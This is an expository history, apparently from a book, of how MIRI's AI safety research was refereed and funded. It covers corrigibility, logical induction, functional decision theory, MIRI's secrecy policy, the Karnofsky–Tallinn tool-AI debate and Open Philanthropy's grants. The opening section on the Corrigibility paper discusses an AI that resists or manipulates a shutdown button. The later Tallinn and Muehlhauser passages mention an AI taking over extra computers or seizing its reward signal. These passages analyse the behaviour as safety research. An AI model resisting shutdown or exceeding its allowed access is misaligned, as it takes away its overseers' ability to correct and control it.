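### A shutdown button and a market in theorems

Once MIRI turned to mathematics, it published much more of its work. *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, began as a technical report in 2014. They presented it in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics, held alongside the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

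The paper concerns an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI tries to maximise one score in normal use and, once someone presses the button, a different score that it earns by shutting down. If it expects a higher score from normal use, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the button, and if it expects a higher score from shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Armstrong had proposed adding a correction to the shutdown score so that the AI expects the same total either way. The paper showed that this wasn't enough, because an AI that doesn't care about the button has no reason to keep it working, or to make sure that any new machines it builds will obey it. It concluded that no known proposal met all the conditions it had set.

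A workshop suited this result because workshop organisers usually want work in progress and review it lightly, whereas a journal referee might well have asked for a solution. The reasoning is also short enough for an attentive reader to check. Related work then went through stricter review. MIRI's list includes *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau for the 2016 Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which Ryan Carey presented at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

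*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, was harder to referee. It deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, but no real reasoner does. For example, a person may know how to compute the trillionth digit of pi without knowing what the digit is.

Garrabrant and his colleagues describe a market that sets a daily price between $0 and $1 for each sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process gradually proves theorems. Each trader is an efficient computer program, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market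 if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. The market is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit it.

Prices in such a market behave much like sensible probabilities. Suppose the market kept charging 20 cents for claims that some remote digit of pi is a 7, and that the digits have no pattern an efficient program could find. A trader who kept selling these claims would lose on about one in ten, win on the rest, and make unlimited money with limited risk. So the price has to move towards 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits. The proof that a logical inductor exists gives an algorithm for one, although the algorithm is far too slow to use.

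The full preprint runs to more than a hundred pages. MIRI also issued an abridged report, and in 2017 a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared at a refereed conference on rationality and knowledge. Referees can judge from a short version whether the definition makes sense and the theorems are interesting, but they would need the full preprint to check all the proofs. MIRI's list shows no journal publication for the full preprint. Journal review matters less in mathematics than in medicine, because a sceptic can check the proofs without a laboratory or data.

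### A referee reads functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offered a replacement for the two leading theories in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. One of its main examples is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise.

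Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't. If *p* is the chance that the box is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So a causal theorist takes both. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so the expected value of doing so is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth only 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $11,000, so an evidential theorist takes only the closed box.

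Yudkowsky and Soares also take one box, but for a different reason. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which the predictor has in effect already computed by modelling the person. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) sums up the rule as choosing the output with the best effects across all instances of one's decision algorithm. The predictor's model of the person is one of those instances.

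The theory differs from the evidential one when a correlation doesn't come from a prediction. If smoking were harmless, but a lesion made people both enjoy smoking and get cancer, an evidential theorist would avoid smoking because it would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares would smoke, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

They sent the paper to a philosophy journal, which rejected it after more than one round of review. One referee, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, took the unusual step of publishing his objections, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He says that he recommended another major revision, but that the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier one. He agreed that it made a significant point, but thought it failed the other ordinary tests of a philosophy paper, which are clear writing, an accurate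 account of earlier work and coherent arguments for the main claims.

Schwarz's most technical objection is to the theory's central idea, in which Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to consider what would happen if its decision function gave a different output. The output of a fixed function for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the function outputs "take one box", supposing that it outputs "take both" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so one could conclude that the closed box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, or, in Schwarz's example, that it would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no account of how to work out probabilities under such a supposition, and without one the theory doesn't determine what an agent should do.

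The best reply comes from Kocurek, another professional philosopher, who accepts causal decision theory himself. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, he argues that most agents never need the impossible supposition, because people don't know exactly what function describes their decision-making. Someone who wonders what would happen if "my decision algorithm" recommended taking both boxes can read the phrase as "whatever algorithm I turn out to have". They are then supposing that they have a different algorithm from their actual one, which is possible. On this reading, functional decision theory still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case.

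This reply works well for people but less well for the agents that MIRI cared about most. An AI able to read its own code could know exactly which function it was running, so it would again have to suppose something impossible. Kocurek thinks philosophers have the tools to handle that case too, for instance by treating the supposition as a change in what the mathematical words mean, but he says it is still open which solution is best. Schwarz had suggested something close to the first half of the reply in his own review, when he asked why the agent couldn't simply suppose that it was the kind of agent who takes one box. Another round of revision might have produced much the same repair several years earlier.

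### The version that got into a journal

Soares was already writing about the same theory with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist with a university post. Their paper takes its title from a puzzle about a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death keeps a book that reliably predicts where people will be. The man can stay, or spend a tiring night fleeing to Aleppo. Causal decision theory has no stable answer, because the more he expects to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. Under functional decision theory, he should stay and enjoy his last evening, since the book will be right either way.

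Soares and Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a workshop on formal epistemology in 2017. MIRI reported in November 2019 that a journal had accepted a revised version. The paper appeared in May 2020, about three years after the workshop, in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most prestigious journals in the discipline (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, said that the two established theories "face fatal counterexamples", but the published journal abstract says only that they "face counterexamples". Schwarz had objected to this kind of claim in the other paper, because most defenders of each theory don't accept that the famous cases refute it. Someone may have made the authors tone it down. If so, it happened late, because a manuscript of the journal version still includes the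 word "fatal".

The published paper did not solve the problem of impossible suppositions. Kocurek quotes Levinstein and Soares as saying that the theory needs "a more worked out" account of them to succeed. A leading journal accepted functional decision theory even though a central part of it was admittedly unfinished, so it is hard to argue that philosophers had excluded the idea. The two papers went to different referees, possibly at different journals, and luck must have played some part, since Schwarz notes that the top journals accept fewer than one paper in twenty. But the outcome fits Muehlhauser's 2011 advice to find a co-author who already knew the literature and how to write for it.

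### What would referees have caught?

Schwarz's report is the best evidence of what MIRI missed by publishing so much of its work without review, because it raises problems that a careful specialist can see and an enthusiastic colleague may not. He noticed that the authors kept switching between asking what would happen if an agent took one box and what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box, two questions that sometimes have different answers. He found that they ignored closely related theories, including a proposal by Justin Fisher and the one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. (The public preprint does name Gauthier among its forerunners, but for a later work.) He also objected to the repeated claim that agents who follow the theory "outperform" the others, because the authors never gave a neutral measure of performance.

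Clever readers on LessWrong did some of the work of referees. In the discussion of *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one reader defended the theory's refusal to pay blackmailers by suggesting that a victim can't be sure whether they are real or only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. Another replied that it makes little sense to be unsure whether one exists, and that if the theory depended on such a view, the authors should have said so in their paper. A referee might have made the same good objection, but forum readers can't require an author to answer it or revise the paper.

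Referees couldn't have settled the basic disagreement. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill tried to make it public in 2019 with *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he remarked that academic decision theorists had said very little publicly about the theory. He asks the reader to imagine two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn to death anyone who takes that box. Taking the right one costs $100. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends taking the left box even though the person can see the bomb.

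The recommendation sounds mad, but there is some arithmetic behind it. Someone disposed to go left will almost certainly never see a bomb there and will save $100, at a one in 10²⁴ risk of burning. Before the prediction is made, going left is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, but for someone already looking at the bomb, it is suicide. Competent people disagree about whether a theory of rationality should evaluate the policy or the act, and referees can't settle that by finding an error. Schwarz likewise found the theory's advice about blackmail "insane" but admitted he thought neither side could prove its case from neutral premises.

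Peer review would also not have assessed whether the research would make AI safer, which mattered most to donors. A referee for the Journal of Symbolic Logic can check that Critch's theorem is true and new, but isn't asked whether future AI systems will resemble the idealised agents in it. MIRI could have published every result in a good journal and still have been working on the wrong problem. Donors needed a different kind of review to judge that, and Open Philanthropy eventually commissioned its own.

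### Research behind closed doors

MIRI started several new lines of research in 2017 and began hiring engineers to work on them. In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of the results private by default. It would release a result only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares gave several reasons. A better understanding of how intelligence works might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Researchers who had to ask whether each new idea was safe to share might start avoiding the most interesting ones. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took a lot of time, which he preferred his staff to spend on research.

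This cut the number of papers on MIRI's list from 72 for 2013 to 2017, or about fourteen a year, to eight for the next four years, or two a year. MIRI's tax returns show that it spent $7.2 million in the first period and $24.2 million in the second, so its output fell from about ten listed papers per million dollars to one per three million.

Secrecy was only one reason MIRI listed fewer papers. Engineers cost more than mathematicians and write fewer papers, and some of MIRI's researchers had begun explaining their work in online posts, which the list omits. MIRI still published some of its research. Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* in 2019, on how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand, and Garrabrant published two more mathematical papers in 2021.

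In December 2020, MIRI reported that the private research had largely failed. Progress had been slow, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. MIRI was honest with donors about this, but it did not publish the research, so outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad, whether the team gave up too early, or whether somebody elsewhere had already solved the problem that stopped them. Other researchers may since have spent years on approaches that had already failed at MIRI.

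Secret research can still be reviewed. Weapons laboratories have long had scientists with security clearance check one another's classified work. MIRI could have asked a few trusted outsiders to do something similar, but if it did, it doesn't seem to have said so publicly. A project grant from a science agency would probably have ruled out MIRI's secrecy policy, since such agencies expect published results. Unrestricted gifts allowed the policy and didn't require MIRI to show anyone what it had found.

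MIRI was right, in principle, to fear that publishing could do harm. A paper that brings dangerous AI closer harms people who never read it, and correcting its errors in peer review only makes it more useful to people who might build that AI. But it is hard to give MIRI much credit for avoiding this harm, because by its own account its research did not get very far.

### From papers to a trade book

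MIRI's list has nothing for 2022 or 2023. At the start of 2024, MIRI said in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. It now says in *Research* that it is trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI by talking to policymakers about the dangers.

The seven papers it lists for 2024 and 2025 reflect the change. Their topics include how countries could verify an agreement on AI, what tests of AI systems can and can't prove, and what an international treaty against superintelligence might contain. All seven are preprints or technical reports. The case for skipping journals is stronger here than it was for decision theory, because a treaty proposal may be out of date before it is reviewed. But skipping them is also riskier, because policymakers are less able than logicians to spot a weak argument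 without help.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public, with the commercial publisher Little, Brown. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building one. MIRI had published its earlier books itself, but this one reached ordinary bookshops. Trade publishers employ editors but don't normally send manuscripts to academic referees. Yudkowsky had been writing for the public without referees since the institute's first years, and the thirteen journal articles published over those two decades were by other people.

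## How did donors judge research that referees had not checked?

MIRI lists no journal article from before 2012, and few of its donors could have followed the mathematics it published afterwards. They had to decide whether the work deserved their money, without the panels and referees that a science agency relies on. Karnofsky's attempt to judge the work is the best documented. It began when he interviewed the staff in 2011, continued with a harsh public essay and a formal review, and led to the largest grants MIRI has received.

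### "Hold" or "sell"?

Karnofsky told the institute's staff in February 2011 that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, but he doubted their work would help prevent it. He knew little about AI research and put little weight on his own doubts, so he looked at what better-informed people were doing. Most of them seemed to ignore the institute, or to disagree with it for much the same reasons he did.

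He therefore asked for results that an outsider could recognise, such as patents, publications and products that would sell. He argued that people with rare insight into intelligence should be able to do something that many others had tried and failed to do. He suggested speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in money and prestige and make the staff test themselves against something other than their own intuitions. The institute's publications were in philosophy, and he questioned their relevance.

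The staff agreed that they should publish more. They said they had little to show partly because they kept changing direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started a programming language called Flare that might have impressed people, then decided it was the wrong problem. The staff were less sure about patents and products because, as usual, they worried about helping careless people build AI.

Good translation software would have been hard to fake, though it would not have proved that the staff could give a machine safe goals.

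The staff had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky asked what he should tell existing donors. He wondered whether the institute was a "hold", meaning that existing donors should keep giving but others shouldn't start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give. He didn't decide, and he thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

### An argument with a donor

Tallinn seemed a good person to ask because the staff had told Karnofsky that Tallinn spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, and found nobody. Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, with Amodei also on the call, and then argued by email until late June. They published the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

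Tallinn, the donor whose name did most to reassure others that winter, judged the institute by its argument and its staff rather than its papers. He said he knew little about its research output. He gave because it had pointed out a problem that many of the AI developers he met hadn't considered. As a lifelong programmer, he could also vouch for the staff's intelligence and their grasp of the subject.

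He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, and compared his position to having a terminal disease. He said that asking the institute for commercial by-products was like insisting that the cure also be good for something else. Karnofsky thought the work was more like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Amodei suspected that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was too vague to apply to whatever happened.

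Most of the emails are about an imaginary machine that Karnofsky modelled on Google Maps. He wrote out a few lines of code for a program that goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome from a fixed set of data, and scores it by how well it matches what the user wants. The program then reports the highest-scoring action but doesn't carry it out, just as Google Maps doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky believed that such a machine could be far more intelligent than people without needing any of the institute's research to make it safe, though a malicious owner could do terrible things with it.

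Tallinn had two main replies. The first was that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short loop that asked for the best action and then performed it. The second was that calling the part that made the predictions a "function" merely hid all the problems, because anything that predicts the world better than any human must itself be extremely intelligent. It might, for instance, take over more computers to answer a hard question. Karnofsky answered that people work out the consequences of actions without performing them, and he saw no reason why a machine couldn't.

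Tallinn finally tried to put the disagreement into numbers. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first general AI would be an adviser of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all this at less than 10% because so many things had to be true at once, and probably less than 1% after considering the evidence. If three independent claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all three are true is only 73%.

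Karnofsky said that this was close to his position, though not exactly it. He also doubted the research for a reason the calculation left out. He expected that, long before anyone built a general AI, people working with more limited AI tools would learn so much that the institute's present research would be obsolete. The two men had explored the reasons for their disagreement in more depth than referees usually do in their reports, but neither was any closer to knowing whether the institute's technical work was good.

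### Three objections to the institute's case

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long essay on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. A year earlier he had thought his doubts might be a layman's mistakes. Since then he had put them to many of the institute's supporters without hearing a convincing answer, and he now thought the doubts mattered. He made three objections to the institute's case and a longer list of complaints about its competence. Muehlhauser replied to nearly all of them that summer, and Yudkowsky responded to one in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

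Karnofsky first argued that a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built one and had a formal argument for its safety, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still thought the chance of disaster would be over 90%, because complicated plans usually fail the first time and, by the institute's own account, even a small error could be fatal. The builders might have specified the wrong values, or given the right values to a machine with a faulty understanding of the world.

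Muehlhauser accepted most of this and added other ways Friendly AI could fail, including that the idea might be incoherent. But he thought not trying would be worse, because somebody would then build an AI without those safeguards. Karnofsky believed there was a safer way to proceed, and the objection would count against the institute only if he was right about that.

That was the machine he had described in his emails to Tallinn, which he now called a "tool". A tool calculates which action would best achieve some goal and shows the answer to a person, whereas an "agent" makes the same calculation and acts on it. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he thought advanced AI probably would too, and people could use it to study safety before letting any machine act by itself. His main complaint was that the institute had published almost nothing on this possibility and seemed to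 assume that a powerful AI would be an agent.

The institute mainly replied that tools need the same experts as agents. For either kind of machine, someone has to work out from the mathematics of the design what it would really do, such as seize control of its reward signal. Muehlhauser also argued that agents would be more profitable. Even if the first six teams were careful and built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent. Yudkowsky explained the institute's silence about tools by pointing out that critics kept proposing different "obvious" solutions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, proposed merging people with machines. The leading AI textbook also discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning tools.

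Later events support Muehlhauser's point about incentives. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that people would connect such a system to the world only once they were very confident that this was safe, but companies now sell AI agents that write and run programs with little supervision. Karnofsky was right, though, that the best systems might start as tools. Today's agents developed from programs that predicted text and answered questions, which are closer to his sketch than to a machine that rewrites its own code until it is superintelligent.

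His last objection was that the institute's work relied on one very specific future, in which a machine suddenly becomes better than people at everything. He put the chance that "Friendliness" would turn out to be a meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant idea at over 90%. Muehlhauser replied that the case required much weaker assumptions: that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds, so someone should start now. This broader argument is easier to accept, but it supports almost any AI risk research, so it gave donors little reason to choose the particular mathematics that interested Yudkowsky.

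### Was the institute competent?

Karnofsky also complained that the people at the Singularity Institute had written an enormous amount without ever stating their case clearly, and that few impressive people endorsed them. He doubted that even their famous supporters shared their views, since Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. Thiel's later break with the institute suggests that Karnofsky guessed right about him.

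He also thought the staff overrated their own rationality. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on the subject and enjoyed them, but said that sensible essays about basketball wouldn't show that the writer could play. He wanted prizes, successful businesses or clear innovations as evidence. The institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness, and nobody had satisfactorily explained the 2009 theft to the public.

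When Muehlhauser saw a draft of the essay, he said he generally agreed with the complaints, or at least agreed that the institute hadn't answered them in clear writing. He admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, had often been irrational about its own management, and had often overestimated its rationality, and he included himself in this. On the theft, he reported that courts had ordered two former employees to repay everything, though the institute had so far recovered only several thousand dollars.

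He defended how the staff spent their time. The institute had neither the money nor the exceptional mathematicians for a Friendly AI team, so it had first built an audience through LessWrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's fiction. He resisted the demand for commercial products because they would distract from the main work. He also pointed out that nobody can quickly test a forecast about the next thirty years.

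Karnofsky couldn't judge the mathematics, but these concessions showed him how Muehlhauser, the institute's director, responded to criticism. He wrote that Muehlhauser's comment counted significantly in the institute's favour, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. This resembled an editor's invitation to revise and resubmit, except that the whole discussion was public and the institute could keep its existing donors whatever he decided.

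### Is a tiny chance enough?

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the quality of the arguments and staff hardly mattered, because the stakes were so high. Bostrom had estimated that extinction would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ human lives, even if people never settled space. By that estimate, a gift with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives on average, more than almost any other gift could.

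Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a huge reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, its expected value exceeds the payment, however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it. Karnofsky thought that donors should give little weight to an estimate with almost no evidence behind it and rely more on what charities usually achieve. Otherwise, any group could claim unlimited support by naming a big enough disaster.

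The institute's staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that they did not use the argument, though others might use it on their behalf. Muehlhauser repeated that they thought the chance of making a large difference was not tiny. Both sides therefore agreed that the institute had to show that it might really succeed, so the quality of its work mattered.

Karnofsky also didn't think that being the only group working on the problem was reason enough to fund the institute. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, a charity-held account that lets the donor recommend grants later, and wait for something better. He thought withholding donations would do more for the institute's mission than giving, because it would give the institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser replied that reforming an existing group was easier than starting another, and that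 improvements cost money.

### The review of 2016

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy says its conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to make AI risk one of its main causes. By 2016 MIRI had the mathematical papers it had lacked in 2011, and Open Philanthropy set out to have them read by people who could understand them.

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff, because a grant would mainly pay for more people like them. This also excluded some older work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had collaborated with MIRI and now advised Open Philanthropy. Four results were about uncertainty in mathematics, and the fifth was about computer systems that reason about their own reasoning.

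Christiano and three other advisers, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah, divided up the four papers that MIRI had written up, with two advisers reading each. Open Philanthropy also engaged seven computer science professors and a graduate student. In its account, Open Philanthropy lists one of these outside reviewers for the paper on self-reasoning and two for each of the others. That makes seven reviews from eight people, a difference it doesn't explain. The fifth result was an early form of *Logical Induction*. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who now ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed it, after hearing it presented in person.

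Dewey spent about a hundred more hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a whole day to compare impressions, and the whole review took more effort than most grant panels put into a single applicant.

### "Unsupervised" mathematics

The outside experts mostly found the papers competent but dull. The exception was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a paper on self-reasoning by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. An AI that installs a new version of itself might first require a proof that the new version is trustworthy and would be equally careful about the version after that. Fallenstein and Kumar showed how to build any chosen number of levels of such reasoning inside existing proof-checking software.

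In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that only about twenty people in the world could have started such a project right away. The reviewer also noticed that the authors hadn't tried the method on any program that updates itself. This result was the only one of the five that had already appeared at an established conference in its field, so ordinary referees and Open Philanthropy's experts agreed about it.

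*Inductive Coherence*, a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, did worse. It gives a procedure whose answers improve as a number *n* grows, but the running time is double-exponential. If that means roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, then at *n* = 10 the procedure needs more steps than there are atoms in the visible universe. One professor added that a user probably couldn't tell how close an early answer was to the final one. The professor called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to not having looked at their other papers very carefully.

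Most of the advisers doubted that the research would make AI safer, which was the more important question. One wrote that *Inductive Coherence* described a reasoner that is eventually very good, which isn't the same as safe. Such a reasoner could be completely certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time, but a machine in the real world has to act before then. The advisers broadly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading systems, so this doubt looks more justified now.

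Open Philanthropy judged that the results, taken together, were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A student with a supervisor would have done much more. MIRI had as much freedom as two or three doctorates would give, but nobody acting as a supervisor, and the comparison suggests that it was wasting effort as a result.

### MIRI's answer to the reviewers

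Before the reviews began, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published some of Yudkowsky's reasons. Yudkowsky expected a useful safety technique to have a very simple core that would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't spent five years on the problem. He thought hard proofs were a sign that MIRI was still confused, and that the immediate benefit came from stating a problem so clearly that other people could see it was unsolved.

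If this is right, donors could learn very little from the reviews, because MIRI expected much the same verdict whether it was succeeding or failing. Donors couldn't then rely on competent outsiders to judge MIRI's progress and would have to trust MIRI's own sense of it, which Karnofsky had been trying to avoid since 2011.

Soares agreed with many of the criticisms. He conceded that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own. He thought they were valuable because simple methods for respecting logic had turned out to conflict with simple methods for spotting patterns, and the effort to combine them had led to logical induction. He didn't mind the enormous running times, because earlier theories of ideal reasoning described methods that no computer could carry out.

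He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very intelligent machines safe without a theory of how they reason. The advisers were more optimistic about this than MIRI, but less hopeful that a small group could change the kind of AI others built. No proof or experiment available in 2016 could have settled either question.

MIRI staff also objected to the choice of papers. They said they had sent Open Philanthropy one paper written for an academic audience, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, and that Open Philanthropy had left it out. A selective conference later accepted it. Including it would probably have raised MIRI's marks for technical quality, though it would have done less to answer the doubts about relevance.

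### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. After the review it gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest so far.

A science panel would normally have turned MIRI down after such reviews. Open Philanthropy said it had strong reservations, but it gave money for reasons that had little to do with the five results. It wasn't sure it had judged the research correctly, since few people were qualified to assess it, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. It credited MIRI with describing in detail, as early as 2001, how hard it is to give a machine the right goals. It also expected a grant to bring more people and a greater variety of ideas into a very small field.

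Open Philanthropy gave some of the money partly to thank MIRI, whose senior staff had spent several times as long on the review as charities usually spend when GiveWell pays them for taking part. It could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose one to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

These are sensible reasons for a donor, though most of them would be improper for a journal, whose editor can't accept a weak paper just because its author had a good idea fifteen years ago. A funder has to ask what will happen if it gives the money, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's past influence was good evidence that it might do something valuable again, even if nobody could predict what.

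### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

Open Philanthropy had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. After only one year, it gave MIRI far more money.

| Year | Amount | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Partial support after the review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | About half of MIRI's budget |
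| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |

The main reason for the 2017 increase was a very positive review of logical induction, which Open Philanthropy (2017) had received from a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had never before found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

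It can make sense for a funder to act on a single enthusiastic review, although the review is weak evidence because a funder that asks enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If nine experts think an idea is worthless and one good judge thinks it might be extremely important, the average rating is low, but the small chance of a great success may be worth more than a safe and minor result. This differs from Pascal's Mugging, where a huge payoff is used to justify acting on a minute chance, because here the chance is larger and there is some evidence for it.

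The later increases are harder to explain from the published reasons. Good Ventures' figure for 2019 includes money added that November to the $2.1 million first awarded. For both the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy said that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee on support for effective altruism had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Its opinion of MIRI had apparently changed little, yet its yearly support rose from $1.25 million under the 2017 grant to $3.9 million under the 2020 grant.

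MIRI's growth probably accounts for most of the increase. In 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI (2020), the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. That budget was more than three times what MIRI had spent in 2017. Open Philanthropy could therefore have given more each year simply by funding a steady share of a growing budget, even if its opinion of the work had not improved.

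About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had partnered with Open Philanthropy to fund this kind of work. A donor in such a partnership doesn't need to read the mathematics, but if he doesn't, his donation isn't a second, independent judgment of the research.

### Small donors do their own research

A donor with $1,000 to give could not hire seven professors to review the research, but could check a charity's finances. In 2011, a supporter went through the Singularity Institute's tax returns to check its salaries and other spending. This kind of check can reveal theft or an extravagant salary, but it can't show whether the research is useful.

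From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing under the name Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations, based on reading a large part of what each had produced and looking at its budget and reserves. Larks put the final choice of charity in a simple code so that readers would form their own opinion before seeing it. Unlike a journal referee, Larks covered the whole field. The comparisons required little from the organisations, but they depended on one volunteer's spare time and taste.

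This method stopped working for MIRI once it began keeping most of its results private. Larks had given to MIRI for years, but decided in 2018 that it was impossible to do so again in good faith. Small donors had to either trust MIRI or stop giving. A large funder can ask to see unpublished work, though Open Philanthropy hasn't said whether it did.

### Backing the enthusiast

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which matched gifts to MIRI in 2025, has a formal method for using conflicting opinions. It asks several recommenders to read the applications. For each organisation, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do once the organisation has received $50,000, $100,000 and so on. The curves usually fall, since the first researcher's salary matters more than a comfortable reserve.

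A program then spends an imaginary budget for each recommender in small amounts, giving each amount to the organisation where that person's curve is highest at that point. The recommenders discuss the results and change their curves if someone persuades them. The donors decide how much influence each recommender has, and can adjust the outcome.

If one recommender in six thinks an application is brilliant and the other five think it worthless, a panel that averages scores will reject it. Under the fund's method, the enthusiast can still spend a share of the money on it. This helps research that most experts find strange, and if Boudreau and colleagues are right that reviewers mark down the most novel proposals, it corrects for that. But the method helps an application just as much when its recommender is wrong or too fond of the applicants.

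### How close were these donors to being referees?

The people who understood MIRI's work best were also the closest to it. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute before he worked at FHI. Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers. In 2012, he and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, had helped Muehlhauser outline a paper on AI risk. Open Philanthropy also favoured the grant partly because MIRI shared its values. A journal would have tried to avoid most of these reviewers. But the advisers still judged MIRI's work more harshly than strangers would judge many charities.

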